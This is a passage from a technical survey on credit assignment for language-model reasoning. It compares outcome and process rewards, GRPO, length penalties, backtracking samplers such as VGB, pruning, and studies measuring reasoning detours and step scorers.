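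This argument applies poorly to language models because their state is the whole prefix, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Suppose a response has 100 steps with two options each, and π takes the first option 60% of the time, while that option appears 50% of the time in the data. If both options led to the same next state, C would be 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When the state keeps the whole history, C is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. The paper acknowledges that, at the level of tokens, coverage of steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. Outcome and process rewards remain comparable, but the theorem's guarantee is weak for both.

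The assumption that step rewards add up to the total is also restrictive. If a verifier marks only the answer, the true reward for every earlier step is zero, and the learner would gain nothing from seeing those zeros. The human labels of Lightman and colleagues provide different information because they can mark a step as wrong even when the final answer is correct, so the theorem doesn't show that such labels are unnecessary.

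It also leaves out models that gather their own data as they learn, as in reinforcement learning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to that case. When a single collection of data could cover every policy reasonably well, the paper's outcome-only method needs at most about H times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem, with rewards that depend on d unknown numbers, in which the number of attempts needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with outcome rewards. So no general theorem can guarantee that waiting for the outcome requires only modestly more attempts.

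### Long tasks and current practice

Long tasks make waiting more expensive. A group teaches GRPO something only if its rewards differ. With success rate p and n responses, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the 16 responses per question that DeepSeek used, this probability is nearly 100% at p = 0.3, but 15% at p = 0.01 and 1.6% at p = 0.001. Each attempt can also be long. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which an AI agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. At that length, 16 attempts take about 2.1 million tokens, and most such groups would be wasted at a success rate of 1%.

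A developer can ease this problem without scoring anything early. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which argues that outcome rewards can suffice for long interactive tasks, considers two ways to score a finished attempt. One gives a score of 1 only if the attempt passes every test, and the other gives the fraction of tests it passes. Using the fraction makes identical rewards less common and still ignores any wrong turns the agent took.

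Most published methods in 2026 still start from the outcome. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable rewards as the dominant way to train reasoning after pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant methods for agents, but notes that researchers increasingly add intermediate signals. For medical questions with no single right answer, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has an AI judge check the finished response against a weighted list of criteria. *Marathoner* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.5 to a 0/1 outcome reward when a judge finds that the agent did highly valuable work late in the task. The bonus should help agents that recover from a bad start, but it might also teach them to delay valuable work.

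*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) argues that outcome rewards leave most of an agent's turns "unsupervised", though group-relative training does update every turn. It gives them all the same credit, however, so in Zhang's example a wrong tool call at turn 3 is penalized no more than the dozens of correct actions after it. *OpenClaw-RL* adds the average of several judgments of each turn to the outcome reward, and reports that this helps on long tasks. Its judge scores each action only after seeing how the environment responded, which is a short form of waiting. But *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) warns that process rewards for agents that operate apps can favor actions that run correctly and achieve nothing.

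Zhang judges that giving every token the same credit is crude but works for shorter responses, and becomes less informative as agents' tasks grow longer. Research effort has moved accordingly, with 31 of the 56 main credit-assignment methods in the survey designed for agents or mixed settings and 21 for reasoning. These counts don't measure how much finer credit helps, and Zhang declines to rank methods tested under different conditions. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, 32 propose ways to cope with intermediate steps that are hard to check, so reliable step scores are often hardest to get where they are most in demand. The large savings that Setlur and colleagues report for progress rewards came from short mathematical solutions.

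Outside training, waiting may be impossible, for example when a safety filter has to check text that a user is already reading.

### Length penalties

A reward given at the end can still discourage detours if it depends on length. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.0002 per token from the outcome reward, the coefficient that *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* uses in its length term. T leads D by 0.20, so the penalty cancels that lead if responses that open with T are 1,000 tokens longer on average. If the detour is longer than that, training favors D, even though D fails twice as often. A developer who thinks saving 1,000 tokens is worth 0.20 of reward may accept this, but one who only wanted to remove padding has made the model worse.

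GRPO can also magnify a small penalty. Suppose four responses are correct, but three have 1,000 tokens and one has 2,000 because it includes a detour. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, every token of the longer response gets −1.73, the same credit that the wrong answer got in the earlier table. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same result, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Without the division, the longer response would get only −0.15. All-correct groups become common as a model improves. At a success rate of 95%, they make up 81% of groups of four.

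A length limit acts like a penalty that takes away the whole reward at once. When DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, the length and accuracy of its responses both jumped. Evidently, some of the reasoning that the old limit had cut off was useful.

Other scores given at the end of a response can penalize a detour for how it reads. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance. Its helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Its safety model scored the reasoning too, so a response could lose reward for a harmful answer that was considered there and then rejected.

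## Act on early scores only when the decision can be undone

Waiting for the finished response avoids wrong early scores but gives up the savings that good ones bring. Another approach is to use early scores while assuming they are always somewhat wrong. A low score may then send the model elsewhere for a while, but it must not rule out a prefix permanently. Suppose the judge wrongly gives opening T a score of 0.4. A search that can return to T loses only time, while one that drops T can never reach the endings that make it the better choice. Potential-based shaping does something similar in training, where later rewards cancel an early drop in the score.

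Rohatgi and colleagues provide the theory for this view. They analyze how the value-guided sampler, which is exact when its scores are exact, behaves when the scores are slightly off.

### A small error that adds up

In the toy task, the model picks a, b or c at random and must avoid c. If the scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, its error never exceeds 10%, however long the prefix. But the sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of the correct 50%.

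Over H tokens, the expected number of a's rises in proportion to H, while its standard deviation grows only as √H. For an error of ε, the shift in standard deviations is

√H · ε/(2 + ε)

| Tokens | Expected a's, exact scores | Expected a's, 10% error | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 1.51 | 0.55 |
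| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.76 | 0.98 |

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two samplers assign to the same event. At 0.98, they hardly ever produce similar responses.

The errors compound because the intermediate values no longer cancel. Each *a* multiplies a response's probability by an extra 1.1, and every token divides it by 1.05, so a response of H tokens, k of them *a*'s, is 1.1ᵏ/1.05ᴴ times as likely as it should be.

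All of these responses still succeed, since the scorer still gives zero to any prefix with a c, but the mix of responses is distorted. That doesn't matter to a developer who wants any correct answer, but it does to one who wants the sampler to take each route as often as the model's own successful responses do.

### A score that arrives one step late

In another example from the same paper, each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. The developer's weighting makes the ideal sampler write 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter, so its scores are always within a factor of two of the prefix's true value.

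They are useless for choosing the next token, though. The candidates differ only in their last token, which the scorer ignores, so they all get the same score. The sampler then follows the base model and writes 1 half the time, for an average reward of 0.50 instead of 0.73.

The score doesn't show whether a choice was good until one token later, and by then a sampler that only moves forward can't undo it.

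A detour puts a scorer in the same position. While the model is writing T's guess, the text may contain no sign that dropping the guess will lead to a better method. A page later, after the model has dropped the guess and found one, even a mediocre scorer may rate the prefix highly, but by then a forward-only search has already made its choice. The delay is also longer than one step, and the early score may be misleadingly low as well as uninformative.

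### How VGB works

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the prompt as the root and the finished responses as the leaves. Each prefix branches into the prefixes one step longer, where a step can be a token or a longer chunk of text.

VGB wanders around this tree. From a prefix s, it can add a step or erase the last one, and it chooses among these moves with probability proportional to the following weights:

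- Add step a: π(a | s) · V̂(s, a)
- Erase the last step: V̂(s)

Here π is the base model and V̂ is the scorer's estimate of the value. VGB can only add a step when it is at the prompt, and can only erase one when it is at a finished response. If the system can compute the true weight τ of a finished response, it uses τ as V̂. The version in the proofs also makes no move half the time, for technical reasons.

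In the running example, suppose VGB treats everything after the opening as one step and uses the scores from the judge who sees only the text. Wrong endings have a weight of zero, so VGB never moves to a wrong ending.

| Current position | Move | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write D | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 69% |
| Prompt | Write T | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 31% |
| D | Finish correctly | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 40% |
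| D | Erase D | 0.90 | 60% |
| T | Finish correctly | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 67% |
| T | Erase T | 0.40 | 33% |

The judge's high score for D makes VGB enter D more often but also makes it leave D more often without finishing, and the two effects cancel exactly.

To see why, give each link between a prefix s and its parent a strength of π(s) · V̂(s), where π(s) is the probability that the base model writes s from the prompt. Multiplying all the weights at s by π(s) turns them into the strengths of the links that meet there, so VGB always picks a link in proportion to its strength. A standard result about such walks is that, in the long run, the time spent at each point is proportional to the total strength of its links. A finished response y has only one link, with strength

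π(y | x) · τ(x, y)

This is the reward-tilted distribution. The scorer's mistakes change how much time VGB spends at unfinished prefixes, but not the proportions among finished responses. In the example, the links to the correct endings have strengths of 0.30 for D and 0.40 for T, so 57% of the finished responses open with T. Exact values gave the same 57%, while the forward-only sampler using the judge's scores gave 31%.

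In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues return the first finished response that VGB reaches to save time, and they acknowledge that this can bias the result. In the running example, this shortcut would produce T about 43% of the time, recovering less than half of the gap.

### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

The main theorem assumes exact weights for finished responses and, for every other prefix, a score within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB then needs about

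H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

moves, ignoring smaller factors, for its finished responses to come within a total variation distance of δ of the target. Longer responses take more moves but are no less accurate. A run may stop at an unfinished prefix, in which case the system has to start again, perhaps H times. That brings the total to about H³, which a known modification reduces to H². Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this kind can't do better.

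If the scores are exact, the weights for adding a step sum to V(s), which is also the weight for erasing one, so VGB is as likely to go back as forward. The H² arises because a walk with no preferred direction takes about H² moves to get H steps from its start. That is about a million moves for a 1,000-token response scored at every token, and about 400 for a solution divided into 20 chunks.

The factor (1 + ε)⁴ matters more for detours. The judge overrates D by a factor of 1.5 and underrates T by a factor of 2, so the bound grows 16-fold. If a scorer gave T 0.01 instead of 0.80, the bound would grow about 41 million-fold. The actual increase could be far smaller; in the running example, VGB with that score would still choose T about once in every 91 moves from the prompt. Backtracking can therefore correct moderate errors, but VGB never visits a prefix that the scorer rates at exactly zero.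 Rohatgi and colleagues show that adding a small constant to every score can help when the scorer's absolute errors are small compared with the value of the prompt.

A second theorem does not require exact final weights and limits the scorer's error only on average. Its guarantee is weaker, since it ensures only that VGB gives most good responses a probability not too far below the right one, and its bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵. The average must also be over prefixes of good responses. Regression on final rewards makes errors small on average over the base model's prefixes, but the paper constructs a case where that is not enough because the prefixes that lead to good responses are rare. A useful detour that the model seldom takes would be one of these rare prefixes.

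### Does backtracking help in practice?

The experiment closest to a detour uses an artificial task in which the model writes blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block is 1 if the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s, and a response succeeds only if every last bit is 0. The second-to-last bit therefore decides whether a block succeeds, but the result shows only in the last bit. The trained scorers learned to judge the last bit long before the one preceding it. During that stage of training, VGB found successful responses in less time than the forward-only sampler, and its lead grew with length. A forward-only sampler with no guidance at the decisive bit gets through ten blocks about once in 1,024 attempts, while VGB can erase a few bits and try again. The task violates the theorem's assumptions, so VGB can work in cases the proof doesn't cover.

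Another task asks a small language model to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closes properly. From one unusual opening, Rohatgi and colleagues drew 3,000 completions with each method:

| Method | Steps per response | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward-only sampler | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
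| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. This version was much faster, but in a separate test its mix of responses was no closer to the target than the forward-only sampler's.

The last row counts against backtracking. Choosing the best-scoring token each time and never revising it gave the highest accuracy, with about a third of VGB's steps, but it found only 18 different correct answers. That lack of variety didn't matter here because the highest-scoring route always worked, but it would on a problem where the only route that succeeds gets a low score.

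VGB helped less in tests with a pretrained model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When the model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the target's mix of lengths better than the forward-only sampler but did no better on two other measures. In a task that required a sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the forward-only sampler's. One forward-only sentence mentioned "hamburgars", presumably because the sampler had already written most of the word when it reached the forbidden letter.

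Later work extends the idea to other kinds of generators. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in blanks in any order, where undoing a choice means blanking it out again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies it to images and robot plans. In test cases where the right distribution is known, the paper's method recovered that distribution with a faulty scorer, while the other scorer-guided methods tested did not. Backtracking still benefits from a good scorer. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), using a weaker scorer substantially lowered the results of every method, including the paper's own backtracking search.

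### How far back a search needs to go

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies how to reach a correct answer in as few steps as possible when a search can resume from any earlier prefix. Suppose a solution needs 20 good steps in a row, each step is good half the time, and a bad step leads to a dead end. Writing whole solutions until one works takes about a million attempts, while retrying each step until it is good takes about 40 steps in all.

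The paper's main theorem shows that the best search never needs to undo more than its latest step. But it assumes that the search has an exact score for each prefix, giving the expected number of steps remaining. With that score, the search never mistakes a detour for a dead end, so it never needs to go back further. If a scorer detected a mistake only a page later, undoing one step would not be enough.

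Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that no efficient search exists if these step counts can be wrong by a small percentage in the worst possible way. They can handle random errors by scoring a prefix repeatedly and averaging. Averaging wouldn't help with a scorer that rates hesitant prose too low, because the scorer would make the same mistake every time. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a version of their method solved 81% of problems in the better of two runs, compared with 74% for a standard tree search. It also used about 20% fewer tokens.

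### Dropping prefixes for good

Pruning, the opposite policy, permanently drops the prefixes with the lowest scores, and it can fail even with exact values. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, responses have 20 binary tokens, and every response that starts with 1 earns 1/512. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so the prefix 0 has a value of 1/1,024. A beam search that keeps up to 512 prefixes drops every one that starts with 0 by the tenth token and ends with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that follows the tilted distribution earns at least 1/3 on average.

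*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for pruning. Its method starts thousands of responses at once. Each time the processor is about to run out of memory, a reward model scores the unfinished responses and the system stops the worst. Ordinary best-of-N sampling, which finishes every response and picks the best, needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward this method achieved on one. In one set of 1,000 responses, stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and kept the winner, but nobody can tell at that point which response will win. The method works because it starts with so many responses that it can lose some very good ones and still have others left.

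*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan et al., 2025) prunes even earlier. In ordinary beam search, a PRM scores each candidate step after the model finishes writing it. The paper's method scores the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each step and finishes only the best candidates. Partial scores correlated with full scores at about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.90 after 64.

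These figures compare two scores from the same PRM, and neither measures whether the final answer is right. The paper's simple formula for the correlation after τ of L tokens, √(τ/L), would give the measured correlations for a text of only 50 to 80 tokens, most of which the model has already written. The correlations are therefore little evidence about a detour that lasts several steps. The paper proves that the risk of dropping the best candidate is small, but the proof assumes that candidates expected to finish higher are also expected to score higher early on, which excludes detours.

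Cheshmi and colleagues report using 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of accuracy, but their detailed results are more mixed. On two mathematics tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost accuracy in all 45 settings. The loss was often under a point with many candidates, but with four candidates and a cut at 32 tokens, accuracy on one test fell from 37.1% to 30.8% while computation fell by 82%. A Qwen model of the same size gained accuracy in 38 of 45 settings, even though it wrote longer and more exploratory solutions. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that pruning made room for new attempts. But the versions with and without pruning keep the same number of candidates per step, so the PRM's partial scores may have been better for choosing candidates than its full scores. They also warn that early rejection can drop the best candidate on tasks where a response's quality becomes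 clear only late, such as creative writing or coding with backtracking.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation describes how well two scores agree across all the responses, while a search for the best answer depends on a few. Suppose a model begins 100 responses:

| Number of responses | Early score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 49 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

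The correlation between early and final scores is 0.93, higher than most real scorers achieve. If the system keeps the 49 responses with the highest early scores, it makes the right decision about 98 responses but discards the two best. The average final score rises from 0.51 to 0.80, so a developer who checked the correlation and the average would conclude that pruning works very well.

Losing the two responses makes a difference of only 0.2 here because the remaining ones are nearly as good. On a hard problem that the model can solve only by a detour, the same pruning would discard every correct answer. That loss can be hard to see in a benchmark average if most of the problems have a direct solution. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt, which is a reason to prune less aggressively on some prompts than on others.

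Permanent early choices can still work well when the opening determines the ending. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) builds a response one block at a time, sampling the most candidates for the first block and fewer for each later one. It keeps the best-scoring candidate for each block and never revises it. With the same amount of computation, this method had a higher win rate than best-of-N in 31 of 32 comparisons covering harmlessness, positive film reviews and grade-school mathematics. In the harmlessness and film review tasks, at least, the opening usually sets the tone for the rest.

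But sampling more openings makes a biased scorer's mistake more likely. If the judge in the running example picks the best of three openings, T survives only when all three are T, which happens 12.5% of the time. With six openings, T survives 1.6% of the time. Quamar and colleagues note that the later blocks may matter more in a story with a plot twist or in code that depends on its final return statement.

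### When undoing is too slow or impossible

On the bracket task, VGB took 23 times as many steps as the forward-only sampler. A developer may accept that for a hard proof but not for a chatbot, where each erased step also keeps the user waiting. A compromise that needs less computation is to store the rejected prefixes and return to them only if the remaining responses fail a final check. This works when a verifier can recognize failure, but it would not recover the two best responses in the table above if the check accepted a score of 0.8.

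Some decisions can't be undone. A system can't take back text that a user has already read, which matters most when that text is harmful. It can hold back the last few sentences and revise them before showing them, but this delays the reply, and if a detour is longer than the held-back text, its beginning will already have been shown. An agent can restore a saved copy of a file it has damaged, but it can't unsend an email.

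## Detours in reasoning: how common they are and whether a scorer can recognize them

Permanently dropping unpromising prefixes loses little if good responses rarely get worse before they get better. In 2026, several groups measured how often this happens by cutting each response at many points, running rollouts from each point, and tracking how the chance of a correct answer changed.

Rollouts detect only some detours. In the running example, T's guess is wrong, but writing it raises the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.80. A study based on rollouts would record no dip, while a scorer that judges the text would mark the guess down. If such a study finds few dips, then scorers that accurately predict the chance of success should rarely penalize detours, but this is only weak evidence that scorers that judge how a response reads will also rarely do so.

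### Why deep dips have to be uncommon

Simple arithmetic limits how many successes can follow a deep dip. Suppose 80 of 100 responses to a problem end correctly. A response whose value has fallen to 0.5 is as likely to fail as to succeed, so each success after such a dip comes with one failure on average. Only 20 responses fail, so at most 20 of the 80 successes can have fallen that far. In general, if the prompt has value v, the share of correct responses that ever fell to a lower value d is at most

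d(1 − v) / (v(1 − d))

| Value of the prompt | Correct responses that fell to 0.5 or lower | Correct responses that fell to 0.2 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | at most 5% | at most 1% |
| 0.80 | at most 25% | at most 6% |
| 0.60 | at most 67% | at most 17% |

If a model nearly always solves a problem, deep dips in value must be rare among its successes, however it reasons. They can be more common among successes on hard problems. With a starting value of 0.10, up to 47% of the successes could have fallen to 0.05 on the way.

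Hard problems cause trouble even when the value never dips. Every successful response to such a problem starts at a value of 0.10, so a system that abandons all prefixes valued below 0.20 would abandon every one of them, even if its scores were exact.

### Counting dips and recoveries

Du and colleagues sorted responses to mathematics problems by how their value changed. They called the value at a step high if at least 32 of 50 rollouts from that point gave the correct answer, and defined six patterns:

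| Pattern | How the value changes |
|---|---|
| High throughout | High at every step |
| Gradual climb | Starts low and ends high, rising over many steps |
| Sudden climb | Starts low and ends high, with at least half the rise in one step |
| Dip and recover | Starts and ends high, but is not high somewhere in between |
| Reached high but ends low | High at some point, but not at the end |
| Never high | Not high at any step |

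The models were the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning called thinking. For the smallest model, turning thinking on raised the share of responses that were high throughout from 24% to 61%, and the other five patterns made up the remaining 39%. Without thinking, the share rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. In both cases, nearly all the increase came from responses that would otherwise never have been high. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and scale help because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, rather than because more responses recover partway through.

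A value that is "high throughout" means that success was predictable, but the response may still contain pages of false starts. The value at the first step is an average over complete continuations, which contain hundreds of further steps when thinking is on. If the model reliably notices and corrects its wrong ideas, the value can stay high the whole time. We can tell that the later text matters because the same 1.7-billion-parameter model has far fewer high starts when it isn't allowed to think.

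The count of dips also has errors in both directions. It misses any response that climbs from a low start, dips and then recovers, because the definition requires a high first step. Noise can also create false dips. Suppose a response has 20 steps and a true value of 0.70 at every step. Each set of 50 rollouts has about a 14% chance of producing fewer than 32 successes, so the response would be labeled "dip and recover" about 69% of the time. The problem is smaller for values near 1, where most of the high-throughout responses must lie.

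To save computation, Du and colleagues also left out thinking responses of more than 600 steps, which were 19% of the total. This probably removed many real detours, because long responses have the most room for a wrong idea and a repair.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, followed the answers themselves. Every 16 tokens, they ran 16 rollouts and recorded which final answer was most common. They then sorted most correct responses into three groups:

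- **Stable success.** The correct answer leads from beginning to end.
- **Rescue.** Another answer leads at first, but the correct one leads at the end.
- **Detour success.** The correct answer leads at the beginning and the end but loses its lead in between.

A small fourth category covers lucky answers, where the response ends correctly although the correct answer wasn't leading at the end.

Across sixteen models and four sets of school mathematics and science questions, models with similar accuracy had very different mixtures of these groups. Two models can therefore get the same test score while one depends much more on revising its reasoning. Responses from one model on one dataset also varied more than the models' averages did, so there doesn't seem to be a typical rate of detours that a developer could apply.

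The most accurate combinations of model and dataset changed their leading answer less often than average and settled on one earlier. This may be because the questions were easy for those models and left less to revise, rather than because changing answers does harm.

These results apply poorly to reasoning models, because Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues limited responses to 600 tokens and only one of their sixteen models was trained to write long reasoning. Sixteen rollouts are also few for deciding which answer leads. If the correct answer's true share is 55% and a single rival has the other 45%, the rival will lead by chance about 26% of the time, so some detour successes are surely sampling errors.

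### Continuing compared with starting again

A high value partway through a response doesn't show that the text so far was worth writing, because the model might have done just as well by starting again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested this by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens.

Two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each wrote a response to 89 competition-style mathematics problems, which gave 178 cases. Bulut cut each response at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and ran four continuations from each point, with 1,024 tokens for further reasoning. The advantage of a prefix of t tokens is

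p(t) − R(t + B)

where B is the 1,024-token allowance, p(t) is the share of continuations that succeed, and R(t + B) is the success rate of fresh attempts with t + B tokens. A prefix of 1,000 tokens thus competes with a fresh attempt of 2,024 tokens.

In some early results, Ministral's chance of success seemed to jump partway through a response. But when Bulut raised the token limit to 4,096 as a control, the model solved the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens. The jump had come when the remaining work fit within the original limit.

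A prefix counted as having value that fresh computation couldn't provide only if at least 75% of its continuations succeeded, its advantage was at least 0.50, and fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time. One of 178 cases met these conditions.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Continuations succeed from a prefix of 16 tokens or fewer | 43 |
| A fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens solves the problem | 37 |
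| Continuations succeed only from the last point tested | 8 |
| Continuations succeed, but without a large enough advantage | 5 |
| The prefix holds value that a fresh attempt lacks | 1 |
| Not reliably solved within these limits | 84 |

The long prefixes were still useful. In the nine cases where Bulut could match the token totals exactly, continuing always beat starting again, with a median advantage of 0.31. In 11 cases from a group of 13, the longest fresh attempts reached the 75% success rate, so the accumulated reasoning mostly let the model reach the same result with fewer tokens.

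One in 178 is weaker evidence that detours hardly matter than it seems, because Bulut's test is far stricter than the standard for a necessary detour. T's advantage over a fresh attempt is only about 0.10, so T would fail the test even though dropping it for good loses 20 percentage points. Lowering the required advantage to 0.25 added only four crossings, but with four attempts per estimate, the study couldn't have detected differences as small as T's. Also, 84 of the cases aren't evidence either way, because the model being tested didn't solve the problem reliably by any route.

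Bulut also took 148 estimates in which one to three of the first four attempts had succeeded, and ran four more attempts for each. After all eight attempts, 55 of the estimates (37%) had three to five successes. Bulut chose these cases for their mixed results, which could explain some of this. But in the second four attempts, which played no part in the selection, 58% of the cases again had one to three successes. If every case had a true success rate of either 0.1 or 0.9, only 34% would have done so.

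Many prefixes are therefore neither sound nor hopeless. A label that records only whether any rollout succeeded marks them all as sound, and a search for the first fatal error relies on a sharp boundary between sound and hopeless that these prefixes don't have.

### Early predictors mostly measure difficulty

Some studies report that a simple classifier can predict from a model's internal activity, after only a few tokens, whether the response will be correct. But Bulut found that most of this success comes from recognizing hard problems.

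The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose half the responses in a test are to easy problems, which the model solves 90% of the time, and half are to hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. A scorer that ignores the responses and gives 1 for every easy problem and 0 for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.90.

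Bulut separates the two sources of success with the formula

AUROC over all pairs = λ · AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) · AUROC between problems

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both responses are to the same problem. A scorer that reads only the problem always gets 0.5 within problems, because it gives every attempt the same score. If a test has one response per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC can't show that the scorer learned anything about the attempt.

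Bulut rebuilt one of the published predictors with public data on 256 responses to each of 128 problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Using the model's internal state after four tokens, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 when responses to different problems were mixed together. Among responses to the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, which is no better than guessing, and it did no better at nine later points up to 512 tokens. In a separate collection of 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the results of other attempts at the same problem had an AUROC of 0.873.

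A predictor trained to ignore differences between problems detected a little information about the attempt. Its AUROC within problems was 0.556 at 32 tokens and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. The information was concentrated in three of the 22 problems that had enough failures to study individually. In two of those three, failed responses were much shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

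Part of this weakness may be inevitable. If all the four-token openings to a problem have nearly the same value, even an exact scorer couldn't use them to tell which attempts will succeed. The test shows that little was visible early in these responses, but not whether a scorer could recognize a detour a thousand tokens later.

Beam search compares partial responses to the same problem, so the score helps only if it is accurate within a problem. A rule that stops any attempt with a low predicted chance of success can be accurate overall and still mostly stop attempts at hard problems, where good attempts start with a low value.

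### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues tested whether language models could find "consequential" steps, meaning those that changed the chance of reaching the response's final answer by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps were consequential when the smallest model answered without thinking, and about 0.5% when it was thinking.

Comparing neighboring steps does not reliably find changes in value. With 50 rollouts at each of two prefixes, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is about 0.28 or larger. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each prefix. Du and colleagues therefore looked for flat stretches in the value, combined all the rollouts within each stretch, and tested the jumps between stretches. When they split the rollouts in half and repeated the test, 97% to 99% of the jumps appeared again, compared with 10% to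 36% of the steps flagged by comparing neighbors one pair at a time. Measures of progress based on eight rollouts per step are likely to be quite noisy.

The AI judges in the test had an easier task than a prefix scorer. They saw the problem, the correct answer, the whole response and the step in question, so they could check what the model did afterward. Du and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are consequential as the judge flags more steps. Even the best judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored only 0.065, compared with about 0.02 for guessing.

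Du and colleagues then trained models, which they call critics, specifically for the task. Because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts, even a perfect critic would not score 1. They estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, by using half of the rollouts to predict labels made from the other half.

| Measure | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, area under the curve | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
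| Noise ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Critics, share of their top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 8–16% | 55–60% |
| Noise ceiling | 72% | 61–62% |

On incorrect responses, the critics' most confident choices were about as good as the rollout data allowed. Some of that success may be shallow, because many of the consequential steps in those responses state a wrong final answer, which is easy to spot. On correct responses, even the most confident choices were usually wrong. Correct responses are the ones that matter for detours, because a critic would have to recognize the step where a model in difficulty found the right approach. Larger critics did not clearly do better.

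The type of step is only a rough guide to whether the step matters. In correct responses without thinking, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential, so a scorer that marks down hesitant text will tend to mark down some of the most helpful steps. Rewarding hesitant text would be no better. In the geometry solution described earlier, only one of two nearly identical self-checks helped, and an AI judge could not pick out the steps that mattered.

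People may have the same difficulty. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could identify which steps in a model's reasoning causally influenced later ones, and found that people misjudged this influence. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about using human labels to determine which steps helped, though those labels can still be accurate about which steps are true.

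Most steps change the value little, so a scorer could predict the value well overall and still miss the few steps that change it a lot. That may be acceptable in a search, but not in a training method that rewards progress, because those steps are what it is supposed to reward.

### When a response can no longer recover

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the point after which a response is lost. Their definition allows for detours. For a response that ended incorrectly, the best reachable value at step t is the highest value at that step or any later one:

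V*ₜ = max over t′ ≥ t of V(sₜ′)

The response is lost at the first step where V*ₜ is 0.1 or lower. Suppose the response's values are 0.50, 0.05, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.01. The fall to 0.05 doesn't count because the value later rises to 0.60, so the response is lost at the fourth step.

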